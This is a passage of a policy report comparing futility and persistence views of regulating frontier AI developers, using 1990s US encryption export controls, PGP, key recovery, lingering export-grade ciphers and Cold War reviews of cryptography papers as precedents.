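# Historical precedents for regulating leading producers of rapidly diffusing technologies

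## The question and how a precedent can answer it

The newest laws on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) apply to a handful of companies. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers "frontier" models, defined as those trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and singles out developers with annual revenue above $500 million. In practice, these are firms such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*. New York and Illinois have since enacted their own laws, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that all three laws share a core of transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

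Other developers give their models away. They publish the weights, the numerical values that control a model's output, so that anyone can download, alter and run these open-weight models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI capabilities, estimates that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months in early 2026. Some open-weight models come from companies that a Californian regulator cannot easily reach. Governments also do not always try to oversee such models. According to *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026), the Trump administration's voluntary review of new frontier models reportedly exempts US companies' open-weight models.

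When a government regulates the few producers who lead a technology, others can learn to make the same thing without being bound by the rule. This worry is older than AI. The question is what such a rule achieves and whether any of it lasts.

Those who favour regulating AI models over their uses argue that this puts the compliance burden on developers and lets everyone else deploy the technology as they see fit (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). That advantage depends on the number of developers staying small.

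### Leaders, followers and the lag

A *leading producer*, or leader, is a firm, laboratory or country that can make something others cannot yet make as well or as cheaply. A *follower* acquires the capability later, often in a place where the rules governing the leader do not apply. The *diffusion lag* is the time between a leader acquiring a capability and followers acquiring a comparable one.

A leading developer can stay ahead even after followers match its earlier capabilities. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains why, using a model in which performance *p* depends on the money *i* that a developer spends on computation, so that *p* = *f*(*i*), and *f* rises every year as chips get cheaper and algorithms improve. The investment needed to reach a given level of performance therefore falls, which brings in followers; this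 is the access effect. Performance at a given level of investment also rises, which lets the biggest spenders reach capabilities nobody has had before; this is the performance effect. The access effect can be steep. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

The exception in their model is when performance cannot usefully improve any further, in which case followers catch up permanently. This matters for older precedents, since a given chemical compound cannot be improved and its first maker has no next version to move on to.

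Toner draws a related distinction in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. A rule with a *frontier target* applies to whoever is ahead at the moment, and can do so indefinitely. A rule with a *fixed-capability target* is meant to keep one particular ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, away from people who would misuse it. The second kind gets harder to enforce every year because the same ability keeps getting cheaper.

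Three more terms recur in this report. A *chokepoint* is a step or input that few suppliers control and most producers need; enriched uranium is the standard example. Even things that are easy to copy can have chokepoints. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, holds that developers lose control of a model's weights once they publish them, but that controls can still work at the right chokepoints. CEPS, a Brussels think tank, proposes the platforms that host the weight files as a chokepoint in *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026). *Displacement* occurs when a restricted activity moves to another place, producer, input or method. A *default* is the setting or feature a user gets without choosing it.

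### The futility view

On the futility view, rules on leaders achieve little because unregulated followers soon supply the same thing. As an argument it has four premises.

1. The rule binds only the producers within the regulator's reach.
2. Followers outside that reach will supply an adequate substitute after a short lag.
3. The users whom the rule is supposed to stop can and will switch to the substitute.
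4. In the meantime the rule burdens the producers it binds and their legitimate customers.

It follows that the rule buys a short delay at a price, and the delay is seldom worth the price.

For AI, the argument depends mostly on the second premise, which Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan defend in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*. They argue that nuclear controls were enforceable, though costly, because bombs need enriched uranium, whereas AI has no such physical bottleneck, its core techniques are well known, and adversaries can match the frontier within months. Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, adds that weights can be copied at nearly zero cost, so controls can at best delay their spread. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that controlling what gets built and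 how it spreads becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that such control blocks good uses along with bad ones.

Kapoor and Narayanan also argue that this approach would do harm, not just fail. A government that tries to maintain control as the lag shrinks has to keep adding restrictions, first on open weights, then perhaps on every model release or on where researchers may travel. And a society that relies on one chokepoint has less reason to prepare for its failure, so the damage is worse when it fails. Toner illustrates how restrictions grow with an imaginary world in which a bomb needs less uranium every year. Inspectors begin with enrichment plants and end up watching anyone who owns a large plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

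The third premise is less secure, and a small mathematical model in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) shows where it fails. A laboratory withholds a model, and members of each outside group find substitutes at random times, at a constant rate λ per year. The chance that a member still has no substitute after *t* years is e^(−λ*t*). The baseline rates are 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for the scattered defenders who might have used the model for protection, which give average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years. After two years, an adversary has a 15% chance of still being shut out and a defender has a 25% chance, so the restriction delays its intended beneficiaries more than its targets.

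These rates are assumptions, and different ones can reverse the order. The more useful result concerns people who would misuse the model if it were easy to get but would not search for a replacement. Their λ is close to zero, so nearly all of them still lack a replacement after two years. Premise 3 is false for these casual users, though it is plausible for determined ones, so Commey does not conclude that release is better. Each of the four policies Commey models, from controlled access to nearly unrestricted release, is best for some values of the inputs.

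A careful person who thinks such rules are futile can accept all this. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves allow that early testing of models, done well, could give defenders time to prepare. Such a person can still claim that the rules only produce delay, and that the value of the delay depends entirely on what other people do with it.

### The persistence view

The persistence view denies that delay is the only product. It too needs four premises.

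1. Leaders meet a new capability, and its dangers, before anyone else does.
2. While they are ahead, a rule can make them produce something further: a test result, a working practice, a product feature.
3. The arrival of followers does not destroy that further thing.
4. Enough followers copy it, or enough users keep it, to change how much harm occurs.

The first premise follows from the performance effect, and Pilz and colleagues conclude from it that overseeing the largest developers can address the most severe risks "at least for a time". The third and fourth premises make the view distinctive. Its defenders argue that three things can outlast a lead.

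*Norms* are shared expectations about how a competent producer behaves. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), compares nine frameworks for frontier AI, including US state bills, a European code of practice and voluntary company commitments. All nine call on developers to write and publish a safety framework, and to assess and mitigate risks. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) expect California's choices in applying SB 53 to affect AI governance well outside the state. Followers may or may not adopt such norms. In one of three scenarios that CEPS describes, open-weight developers gradually adopt them because they care about their reputation and want access to the European market. In the most pessimistic scenario, regulators fail to keep up with the models.

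*Information* can help even if nobody imitates anybody. Toner calls the lag between leaders and followers an "adaptation buffer". During this period, defenders can see from the leaders' models what everyone will soon be able to do, and prepare for it. They might screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment or help power companies rework their security. A hospital that fixes a software flaw in that time stays protected against it after the followers catch up. But the buffer only helps if somebody uses it, and Toner warns that it could be too short to prevent huge damage.

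*Defaults* last because most people don't change them. They can also last because the devices and software already in use, the *installed base*, keep old features long after the rules change. The usual objection is that a safeguard anyone can remove is worthless, and on some open-weight models removal takes minutes. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, replies that the possibility of removal is no reason to leave safeguards out. That seems right for casual users, whom even a little friction deters, but a removable safeguard offers no protection from someone who has already decided to make a pathogen.

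*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) uses the early internet to argue that early choices about technical design and governance can have long consequences, and that safety should therefore be built in at the start. Early mistakes can last for the same reason. Stout cites a study by Ernest Liu and colleagues of a 2007 US export rule aimed at China. The rule reduced imports of the targeted goods in the short term, but it also led the affected Chinese firms and their suppliers to spend more on research and file more patents in the technologies that the United States was trying to withhold. Because a rule's lasting effects can include a stronger rival, or a government power that outlives the emergency that justified it, evidence that something persisted is not by itself evidence that the rule was a good idea.

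### Three kinds of rule

Rules on leading producers differ in purpose, and followers undermine them in different ways. Much of the disagreement comes from treating these rules as if they were all the same.

An *access restriction* aims to keep a capability away from certain users. For example, in June 2026 the US government demanded a licence before foreigners could use two of Anthropic's models. Such a rule fails for each user who finds one willing supplier, even if nine producers out of ten comply.

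A *safety requirement* aims to make a product less dangerous to its users or to third parties. It is still valuable if only nine out of ten comply. If accidents are spread evenly over users, a follower who takes a tenth of the market with an unsafe version removes about a tenth of the protection. The loss can be larger in two cases. If the unsafe version is cheaper, its share will grow beyond a tenth. If the harm comes from a few people who deliberately seek out the unsafe version, the requirement is in effect an access restriction.

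A *disclosure duty* obliges a producer to publish or report what it knows. SB 53 is mainly a disclosure law. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes its requirements for written governance frameworks and safety incident reports. Published reports remain available after followers catch up, but they may cover a shrinking share of what people use, and old ones may go out of date. A disclosure duty is most useful while the leaders keep advancing, because their latest reports then show what followers will offer next. The reports lose this predictive value if the technology reaches a ceiling.

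### What would count as evidence

For each precedent, we ask what the rule achieved while the leaders were ahead, what happened once others caught up, and what remained afterwards. Suppose a harm was rising steadily before the rule. If the futility view is correct, the harm falls below that trend while the leaders are ahead and returns to it when the followers catch up. If the persistence view is correct, the harm stays measurably below the trend, and we can trace the difference to a cause, such as followers who adopted the leaders' standard or machines that still run the old feature.

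If a rule delays a harm's growth by two years and the harm then resumes its old rate of growth, it stays below its earlier trend for as long as it keeps growing, even if nothing of the rule survives. This reduction is real, but it comes from the delay. It supports the persistence view only if somebody used the two years to build something that lasted.

The existence of an unregulated follower does not show that a rule failed, because the follower may have few customers or may have copied the safeguard. A rule that is still in force may also have stopped mattering long ago, so its survival does not show that it works.

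The more basic difficulty is that we can't observe what would have happened without the rule. Governments tend to act when a problem is at its worst, which is often when it would have eased anyway. Harm that never happened leaves no record. Leading producers may also have been about to do what the rule required. This may be true of the AI norms described above, since CSIS finds that the state proposals that became law were the modest ones that mirrored industry practice. Some norms that appear to have spread from law to industry may have started in industry.

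A comparable country or product outside the rule can partly show what would have happened without it. A clear starting date and measurements by someone other than the regulated firms also help. A case that offers none of these is weak evidence, especially for claims about lasting norms, because norms are the hardest of the three to measure and the easiest to attribute to a rule in hindsight.

The choice of cases also affects the answer. A writer who begins with encryption will probably conclude that control is futile, since the lesson "usually drawn" from it, as *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) notes, is that export controls struggle against software that people can copy at almost no cost. Nuclear weapons suggest the opposite, though *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) found 43 studies using that comparison with widely varying methods. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*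 (2018) asked for lessons from successes as well as failures, but successes are harder to study because controls that worked quietly may have attracted less writing than those that failed.

The eight cases below cover information, chemical products, consumer devices and AI models, because these differ greatly in how easily a follower can copy the leader and together include all three kinds of rule. The cases also include both encryption, the favourite example of people who hold the futility view, and the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals, which has a reputation for success.

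## Encryption export controls and PGP

For most of the twentieth century, governments were the main users of strong encryption. Personal computers and the internet gave everyone else a use for it, and by the early 1990s American firms, which made most of the world's general-purpose software, could have built it into ordinary products sold worldwide. The US government tried to stop them from selling it abroad, but loosened the rules in steps and dropped most of them in January 2000. Commentators cited this precedent again when the US government restricted two of Anthropic's models in June 2026.

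The controls restricted foreign access to strong encryption so that American intelligence agencies could keep reading foreign communications. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), the most thorough study of the policy, says the official aims were to delay the spread of strong encryption and to give the government a way to monitor and influence what companies built. Senior intelligence officials accepted that they would lose much of their ability to read these communications in the long run. Defenders of the controls never promised more than delay, so it is fair to judge the policy by how much delay they got and what they did with it.

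### Key length

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The key is a string of bits (zeros and ones), and an eavesdropper with no better method can try every possible key. A key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each extra bit doubles the number of keys to try.

In January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) broke a 40-bit key with a single $83,000 graphics computer, which tested about 830,000 keys a second. At that rate, trying all 2⁴⁰ keys (about 1.1 trillion) would have taken about 15 days. The right key turns up halfway through on average, and the student found it in eight days. A 56-bit key has 2¹⁶ = 65,536 times as many possible values, so the same machine would have needed about 2,750 years to try them all.

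A year later, a student at Berkeley linked 250 computers and tested 100 billion keys an hour (Denning, 1997, *Encryption Policy and Market Trends*). The table shows how long each set-up would take to try every key.

| Key length | Possible keys | One graphics computer, 1996 | 250 linked computers, 1997 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10¹² | 15 days | 11 hours |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10¹⁶ | 2,750 years | 82 years |
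| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 10²⁵ years | 4 × 10²³ years |

The Berkeley student got lucky and needed only 3.5 hours. The 56-bit row understates the risk because special-purpose chips are much faster than ordinary computers. Seven cryptographers estimated in 1996 that a $10 million machine could find a 56-bit key in 13 hours. The Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977 and much of the world's business used, had 56-bit keys.

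Key length only sets an upper limit on security. Two researchers found that they could guess the keys in Netscape's web browser in under a minute, regardless of their length, because the program did not generate them randomly enough.

### Munitions and the 40-bit limit

American law listed encryption products as munitions, so exporters needed a licence from the State Department. The department had no deadline, and no court could review its decisions. It could also ignore *foreign availability*, meaning whether suppliers outside the United States sold comparable products. The Commerce Department ran a second, less strict list for "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. The law required its officials to decide within 120 days and to consider foreign availability. Much of the fight over encryption was about which list a product belonged on.

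In 1992 the government and the Software Publishers Association, a trade body, agreed on a shortcut that let mass-market software move to the milder list if it used one of two approved ciphers with 40-bit keys. The National Research Council looked for an analytical basis for that number, found none, and concluded that it was most likely a political compromise. Products made only for banking could use keys of any length, and foreign subsidiaries of American firms could generally get licences for encryption stronger than 40 bits.

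The United States did not restrict encryption domestically, but its export rules still affected Americans. Selling two versions of a program costs more than selling one, mainly because the company has to market and support both. Netscape sold a browser with strong encryption in shops and offered a 40-bit version as a free download, which was also available abroad. Most Americans chose the download. Microsoft shipped a version of Windows NT worldwide with a 40-bit module that domestic customers could replace, but the committee expected that many would not replace it.

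### PGP and the printed book

Philip Zimmermann, an American programmer, wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email, in the first half of 1991. A bill then before the Senate included a nonbinding resolution that makers of secure communications equipment should give the government a means of access. In *Declaration of Philip R. Zimmermann*, he told a court that he wanted people to have strong encryption before it became illegal. He gave the program to friends, and one of them posted it to an internet discussion group with the label "US only". In *PGP Marks 10th Anniversary* (2001), Zimmermann admits he thought the label controlled where the posting went, when it was only advice to readers. Volunteers in several countries improved the program, and by September 1992 it was available in about ten languages.

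The US Customs Service investigated Zimmermann for three years on suspicion of exporting munitions. In January 1996 his lawyer, Dubois, published a letter from the US Attorney's office saying it would not prosecute (*News Release*, 1996). So no court decided whether posting a program on the internet counts as exporting it.

Many programmers thought the case was absurd because the code was already widely available. The National Research Council gave a more sympathetic account of the government's reasoning. It observed that two copies of a good encryption program abroad would not threaten national security, but 20 million might. On this reading, officials were worried about PGP becoming popular, and the munitions law was the only tool they had, though it was poorly suited to the purpose. Zimmermann has said more than once that the investigation made PGP more popular. He is not neutral, but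 the claim is plausible.

Printed books were harder for the government to control. The State Department had allowed the export of *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook containing working source code, but refused to allow the export of a floppy disk holding the same code. The distinction had some logic, because typing in the code takes effort and introduces errors, and a policy of denial works by adding up such obstacles. In 1995 MIT Press tested how big the obstacle was by publishing all of PGP's source code as a book, in a typeface that a scanner could read. The publisher asked the State Department whether it could export the book and never got an answer.

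In 1997 PGP's makers went further and printed a new version as 12 volumes totaling 6,000 pages. The Irish Times' *Publish and be scanned* reported at the time that activists took the books to Norway and scanned them, and that Zimmermann's company had no part in it. But Hoffman (2020), then a manager at the company, recalls in *The History of Code is Free Speech* that he packed a set of the books himself and gave it to someone who sent it abroad by courier. Export officials opened an inquiry and dropped it two weeks later after concluding that selling a book is legal.

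More than 70 people spent over 1,000 hours on the scanning, according to a text quoted by Financial Cryptography (2008). If that is the total, the work took about ten minutes a page. The volunteers only had to do it once, since later copies needed no scanning, so the rule was ineffective against people this determined.

### Bernstein's lawsuit

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, used the same weakness in the export controls to challenge them in court. Some cryptographers had voluntarily sent their papers to the National Security Agency (NSA) for review, but Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption algorithm and program without asking anyone. He sued in February 1995, arguing that the licence requirement was a *prior restraint*. American courts rarely allow such restraints, which require people to get official permission before they speak.

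District Judge Marilyn Patel held in April 1996 that source code is speech. In August 1997 she ruled that the encryption regulations violated the First Amendment and barred the government from enforcing them against anyone who used, discussed or published Bernstein's program, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. She then suspended her order while the government appealed. In May 1999 a three-judge appeals panel upheld her ruling in an opinion by Judge Fletcher.

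That opinion stood for less than five months. On 30 September the appeals court decided to rehear the case before a larger bench, and the order by Chief Judge Hug (1999), in *Daniel Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*, withdrew the panel's opinion. Before the court could rehear the case, the government changed the rules in January 2000 to provide a licence exemption for publicly available source code, according to the IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*.

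Bernstein largely got what he wanted, but no appeals court ruling in his favor remains in force. The litigation probably helped to end the controls, since the government had lost twice and risked a binding loss if it continued. Its effect is hard to isolate because the software industry was also pressing Congress for the same change.

### The key recovery bargain

During these disputes, the Clinton administration tried to use the export rules to secure a more lasting arrangement called *key recovery*, in which a third party would hold a spare key to each product and the police could obtain it with legal authority. The first version, the Clipper chip of 1993, encrypted voice calls, and two government agencies would each hold part of every key. Industry objected, especially to the government holding the keys, and few people outside government wanted the chip.

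The second version was a trade. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology*, written for members of Congress, sets out the terms that took effect at the end of 1996:

- Commercial encryption moved from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's list.
- A product with key recovery could have keys of any length.
- A company could export 56-bit products without key recovery for two years, after a single review, if it promised to develop key recovery in that time.
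- Export licences ran for six months, and the government would not renew them for a company that fell behind.

(Hoffman places the move off the munitions list after the printed book and treats it as a consequence. The dates rule this out, since the book came out in mid-1997.)

Officials were trying to turn a temporary lead into a permanent default. They conceded that strong products without key recovery already existed, but said few people used them and hoped later generations of software with key recovery would displace them. If American firms had all built in key recovery while they still dominated the market, foreign firms might have had to match it to work with American software.

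The spare-key policy failed within two years. Businesses wanted spare keys for stored files, because an employee who loses a key can lock a company out of its own records. They had much less use for spare keys to messages in transit, which wiretappers cared about, because nothing is lost if one of those keys disappears. Foreign governments and competitors also told customers, falsely, that every American product had a back door, and the policy made this claim believable.

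In September 1998 the administration said it would let companies export 56-bit products without key recovery to all but seven countries. By then 56-bit encryption was no longer secure, since volunteers had publicly broken a 56-bit DES key in 1997. In September 1999 the administration announced that it would drop both the key recovery condition and, with some exceptions, the limit on key length, and it issued rules to do so in January 2000.

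Key recovery never became the default because most customers did not want it, and the government could press it on them only through a licence system that was losing support every year.

### How much the controls slowed anyone

The best-known evidence that export controls were futile comes from *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999), a survey that found 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. At least 167 of them used ciphers stronger than DES. An earlier version of the survey had found 656 foreign products in December 1997, so the supply was growing quickly. Hoffman and colleagues judged that foreign products were on average about as good as American ones.

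Americans for Computer Privacy, a coalition that lobbied against the export controls and counted Microsoft and America Online among its members, paid for part of this work. Two of the five authors worked for Network Associates, which by then owned PGP. These ties don't make the count wrong, and the team published its list of products so that others could check it. But counting products favours the sponsor's case, because a product with ten customers adds as much to the total as one with ten million. The researchers found most of the new entries through web searches. In an earlier round, the surveyors had obtained copies of fewer than a tenth of the products whose brochures they held.

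The National Research Council asked instead how much people used encryption, and concluded that the controls had a "nontrivial impact" in slowing its use worldwide. It gave three reasons. The controls had clearly reduced sales of American encryption abroad, which is why American firms complained about them. Very few foreign firms offered encryption inside ordinary software such as word processors and browsers, so they had not filled the gap. And American companies made over half of the world's information technology sales, so most of the world did without whatever those companies left out of their products.

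The committee also added two caveats. First, some of the most important foreign targets, including the major powers, already used encryption they had developed themselves. It was in practice unbreakable, and controls on American products could not affect it. Second, hardly anyone used encryption in the United States either, where it was legal at any strength, so foreigners might have gone without it because they didn't care about it. The committee thought that indifference and the controls were probably both responsible.

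The United States is the nearest thing to a comparison group, because people there were free to use any encryption. Denning cites a survey in which 17% of American companies used encryption for confidentiality in 1995, and a December 1996 count in which only 10% of public websites offered encrypted connections. If use was that low in the United States, the export controls cannot have been the main reason it was low elsewhere. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the controls also weakened the software that Americans used. Without them, Netscape's free download would have had strong encryption for everyone from the start.

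The two studies are compatible. By 1999 a person who wanted strong encryption could get it from hundreds of suppliers or download PGP, but most people were not looking and used whatever came with their software. Commey's model predicts this pattern for casual users. Delaying their adoption of strong encryption was worthwhile to the government, because an agency that collects foreign communications in bulk benefits whenever an ordinary company sends its messages unencrypted. If the controls had been meant only to stop a few dangerous people, delaying casual users would have achieved almost nothing.

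Neither the length of the delay nor what the agencies learned during it is public. A few years seems a reasonable guess for the delay, because in 1996 the committee already expected demand for encryption to surge, and the controls ended in 2000.

### The cost to American firms

The costs are nearly as hard to estimate. The committee thought that the controls affected a market worth at least a few hundred million dollars a year, and it could not rule out tens of billions. Nobody can count lost sales, because a foreign customer who expects a long wait for a licence may never contact an American supplier, and a customer who buys a German product may have preferred it anyway.

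Some individual losses are clear. When an American bank wanted to use encryption at its branch in China, the State Department held up the export because of China's human rights record, and a Swiss firm got the contract. Another company waited more than a year for permission to use its own software to communicate with its foreign offices, although officials had called the approval a formality.

Brokat, a German company, is the most striking example of a follower that the controls helped. It entered the internet banking software market by offering stronger encryption than German banks could get in Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers. A government advisory committee, quoted by Hoffman and colleagues, reported in 1998 that Brokat had scarcely existed four years earlier and now had 250 employees and half of the European internet banking market. Encryption brought in a tenth or less of its revenue;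 Brokat used it to win customers and then sold them other things.

The American exemption for banking software should have prevented this. Presumably it did not help because it covered only products made specifically for banks, and a browser is a general-purpose product. One company is weak evidence for an industry-wide effect, and the advisers who chose the example, some of them from industry, thought the controls were hurting American firms. Still, the example is consistent with the study of Chinese firms that Stout cites.

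### Weak ciphers that outlived the rule

The longest-lasting remnant of the export controls was a set of weak encryption options that nobody had meant to keep. When a browser connects to a secure website, the two first agree on a cipher. In the 1990s exported browsers could use only weak ciphers, so a website that wanted foreign visitors had to offer one too. The engineers who designed the protocols for secure web connections therefore included "export-grade" options, even in TLS 1.0, a standard published in 1999, when the controls were about to end. Hardly anyone needed these options after January 2000, but many servers kept them to support old software (Adrian, Bhargavan et al., *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, 2019).

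In 2015, researchers published two related flaws, FREAK and Logjam, which showed that continued support for export-grade encryption endangered even people with up-to-date browsers. In both, someone who could tamper with a connection could trick a modern browser and server into falling back on export-grade encryption, which had become easy to break. FREAK depended on mistakes in particular programs, whereas Logjam came from the design of the protocol itself. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2015) reported that 8.4% of the million most popular web domains were vulnerable to Logjam when it was announced in May 2015, as were about 15% of the mail servers scanned.

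FREAK had exposed more servers. On 3 March 2015, 36.7% of web servers with trusted certificates still supported the export-grade option it relied on. A week later the figure was 6.5%, and a year later 1.8%, according to Adrian in *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography*. Operators could evidently have switched the option off years earlier with almost no effort, but it survived because nobody had a reason to look at it. Cleanup was slower in 2016 after the discovery of DROWN, a flaw in an even older protocol with export-grade ciphers. The vulnerable share of trusted servers fell only from 22% to 16% in nearly four weeks.

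These figures count vulnerable servers. They do not measure how many people were attacked, so the harm could have been anything from negligible to serious. The cause is much clearer, since export-grade options existed only because of the export rules. This makes them one of the best-documented cases of a rule's effects outlasting the rule.

Mobile phones also kept a weak cipher from the period of export controls. In 1998 a European standards group designed GEA-1 to protect data on second-generation phone networks. The specification called for a 64-bit key and a "generally exportable" cipher. In *Cryptanalysis of the GPRS Encryption Algorithms GEA-1 and GEA-2* (2021), Beierle, Derbez and colleagues found that GEA-1 gave only 40 bits of security. They tried a million random variations on the design and none was nearly as weak, so they concluded that the designers had weakened it on purpose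 to satisfy export rules.

Those rules were European. France, for instance, had just relaxed its restrictions on ciphers that someone could break by trying 2⁴⁰ keys. Forty bits had become a familiar threshold on both sides of the Atlantic, but the evidence does not establish whether the American number had spread to other governments or the French rule had its own origin.

The standards body banned GEA-1 from new phones in 2013, but Beierle and colleagues found it in all six phones they tested, released between 2016 and 2018. None of the 100 network operators in a survey was using it. An attacker could still exploit a phone's support for GEA-1 in some circumstances, but CASA (2021), the Bochum research group that includes several of the researchers, says that GEA-1 no longer poses a serious threat because most traffic now uses newer networks and has other encryption on top. The phone industry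 has since added a certification test to check that new handsets don't support GEA-1.

### Intrusion software and today's reporting duties

Governments continued to control exports of security software after 2000, but their target changed. In December 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about forty countries that coordinate their export controls, agreed to restrict products that create, deliver or operate *intrusion software*, which gets past a computer's defences to take data or change how a program runs. The members were worried about companies that sold spying tools to repressive governments.

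The US Commerce Department proposed a rule to implement the agreement in May 2015. Security companies and researchers protested that it would restrict ordinary defensive work. A researcher who found a flaw in foreign software might have needed a licence to report it to the company that made it. The department withdrew the proposal, and American negotiators went back to the other members, who agreed in 2017 to exempt disclosing flaws and responding to attacks. The department issued a new rule in October 2021, which took effect in March 2022. It allows most such exports without a licence and focuses its restrictions on sales to certain governments and countries. The new rule came eight years after the original agreement, and most of that time was spent trying to separate attackers' tools from defenders' tools, which are often the same.

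A company can now export most encryption products from the United States without an individual licence, whatever the key length, but for many products it must still send the Commerce Department a yearly report that lists and classifies them. More sensitive items, such as some high-capacity network equipment, need a government review first, and sellers of some of these must also report their sales twice a year. In 2021 the department dropped the yearly report for many mass-market products. It also stopped requiring people who publish encryption source code to notify it by email, unless the code uses non-standard cryptography.

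## Restrictions on publishing dual-use research

The export controls on encryption applied mostly to products, but the NSA also worried about the papers mathematicians published. Publications in biology later raised the same concern. Much scientific research is *dual-use*, meaning that people could apply its results for good or for harm. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel that advises the US government, therefore also uses a narrower category. Its *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) defines *dual-use research of concern* as work that others could directly misapply to threaten public health, agriculture or the environment, among other things.

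A restriction on publication falls on the laboratory that gets a result first. For a while only its members know how they did it, so a government has to persuade only a few authors and a journal. The authors usually depend on public grants and care about their reputations, which makes them easier to persuade. Once they publish, anyone can copy the result for free and nobody can take it back. The restriction's weakness is that another laboratory may make the same discovery, and will probably make it sooner if it has heard that it is possible.

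A restriction *contains* information if the people who would misuse it never get it, and *delays* it if they get it later. Sometimes a restriction does neither and only *labels* the information as hazardous, which may attract readers who would otherwise have missed it.

### Voluntary review of cryptography papers

In 1977 Joseph Meyer, a member of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), wrote to warn it that talks at its upcoming symposium on new encryption methods might break the law on arms exports. Meyer worked for the National Security Agency (NSA) but gave only his home address. The IEEE held the symposium anyway. Professors presented some of their graduate students' papers, so that the universities would stand behind the speakers if the government prosecuted. The government did not prosecute, and the NSA's director said that Meyer had acted on his own.

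Researchers also faced official pressure. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) reports that the Patent Office ordered George Davida, a computer scientist in Milwaukee, to keep his own encryption device secret or face a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. The office gave no reasons and no end date, and it dropped the order in June 1978 after protests. The National Science Foundation also agreed to send the NSA proposals for cryptography research, which gave the NSA influence over grants. In 1980 the NSA objected to two proposals by Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, who had helped invent the RSA encryption method. The foundation funded both anyway, after working out terms for reporting any results that might need classification.

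To settle the wider dispute, the American Council on Education set up a nine-person study group in 1980 that included mathematicians, computer scientists and the NSA's general counsel. The group considered a compulsory system but rejected it, partly because its members had no security clearances and could not judge how much secrecy the NSA needed. It recommended a voluntary system in which an author would send a manuscript to the NSA and a journal at the same time. The NSA would promptly return it with any changes, deletions or delays it wanted and, as far as it could, its reasons. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser, but would be free to publish even after losing the appeal.

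Davida, a member of the group, dissented. He thought nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge that applied to real codes, and he feared that a voluntary system would be a first step towards a compulsory one.

By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and found security problems in two, and Wallerstein reports that everyone involved was satisfied with how those two cases were resolved. But Pierce (1984) writes in *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment* that researchers had "all but officially ignored" the voluntary scheme. That is hard to reconcile with the 46 reviews, a respectable number for a new and optional procedure in a field that published fewer than 100 papers a year. However, MIT, Rivest's university, already routinely sent all of its cryptography results to the NSA and may account for many of the 46. Pierce also based his judgment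 on a book published in 1982, when the scheme had barely started. Probably some researchers cooperated from the beginning and many others never did.

The scheme suited a field with a few dozen researchers, most of whom knew one another, and a single agency that could judge their work, but neither condition would last. The NSA expected companies to bring more people into cryptography and worried that one of them would publish a "blockbuster" before its reviewers could react. When cooperation was patchy, the agency threatened to enforce the export rules against authors, much as Davida had predicted, although a 1978 Justice Department memorandum had already concluded that this would be unconstitutional. By 1995, Bernstein chose to sue the government rather than ask its permission.

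Pierce compares the scheme with earlier attempts at voluntary censorship. A programme in the First World War largely failed because publications outside it printed the censored material. American newspapers generally complied with a Second World War code, which was narrow and listed the kinds of military information to leave out. The NSA could hardly have issued an equally precise list, since naming sensitive topics would have hinted at which foreign codes it could read.

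The review also came too late for the most important results. The National Research Council dates several major advances in academic cryptography to the late 1970s, and the NSA was reacting to them. The review did not stop the field's main ideas from spreading, since they were already in print, and there is little sign that it delayed later ones. It may have kept something sensitive out of two papers.

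### The Progressive and the hydrogen bomb

The government had a much stronger legal position over nuclear weapons information. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about the design of these weapons is "born classified", meaning it is secret from the moment anyone produces it, even a private citizen with no access to government documents. In 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to publish an article by the journalist Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland said he had worked it out from unclassified sources. In March a federal court granted the government an injunction against publication, one of the very few times an American court has imposed a prior restraint on the press.

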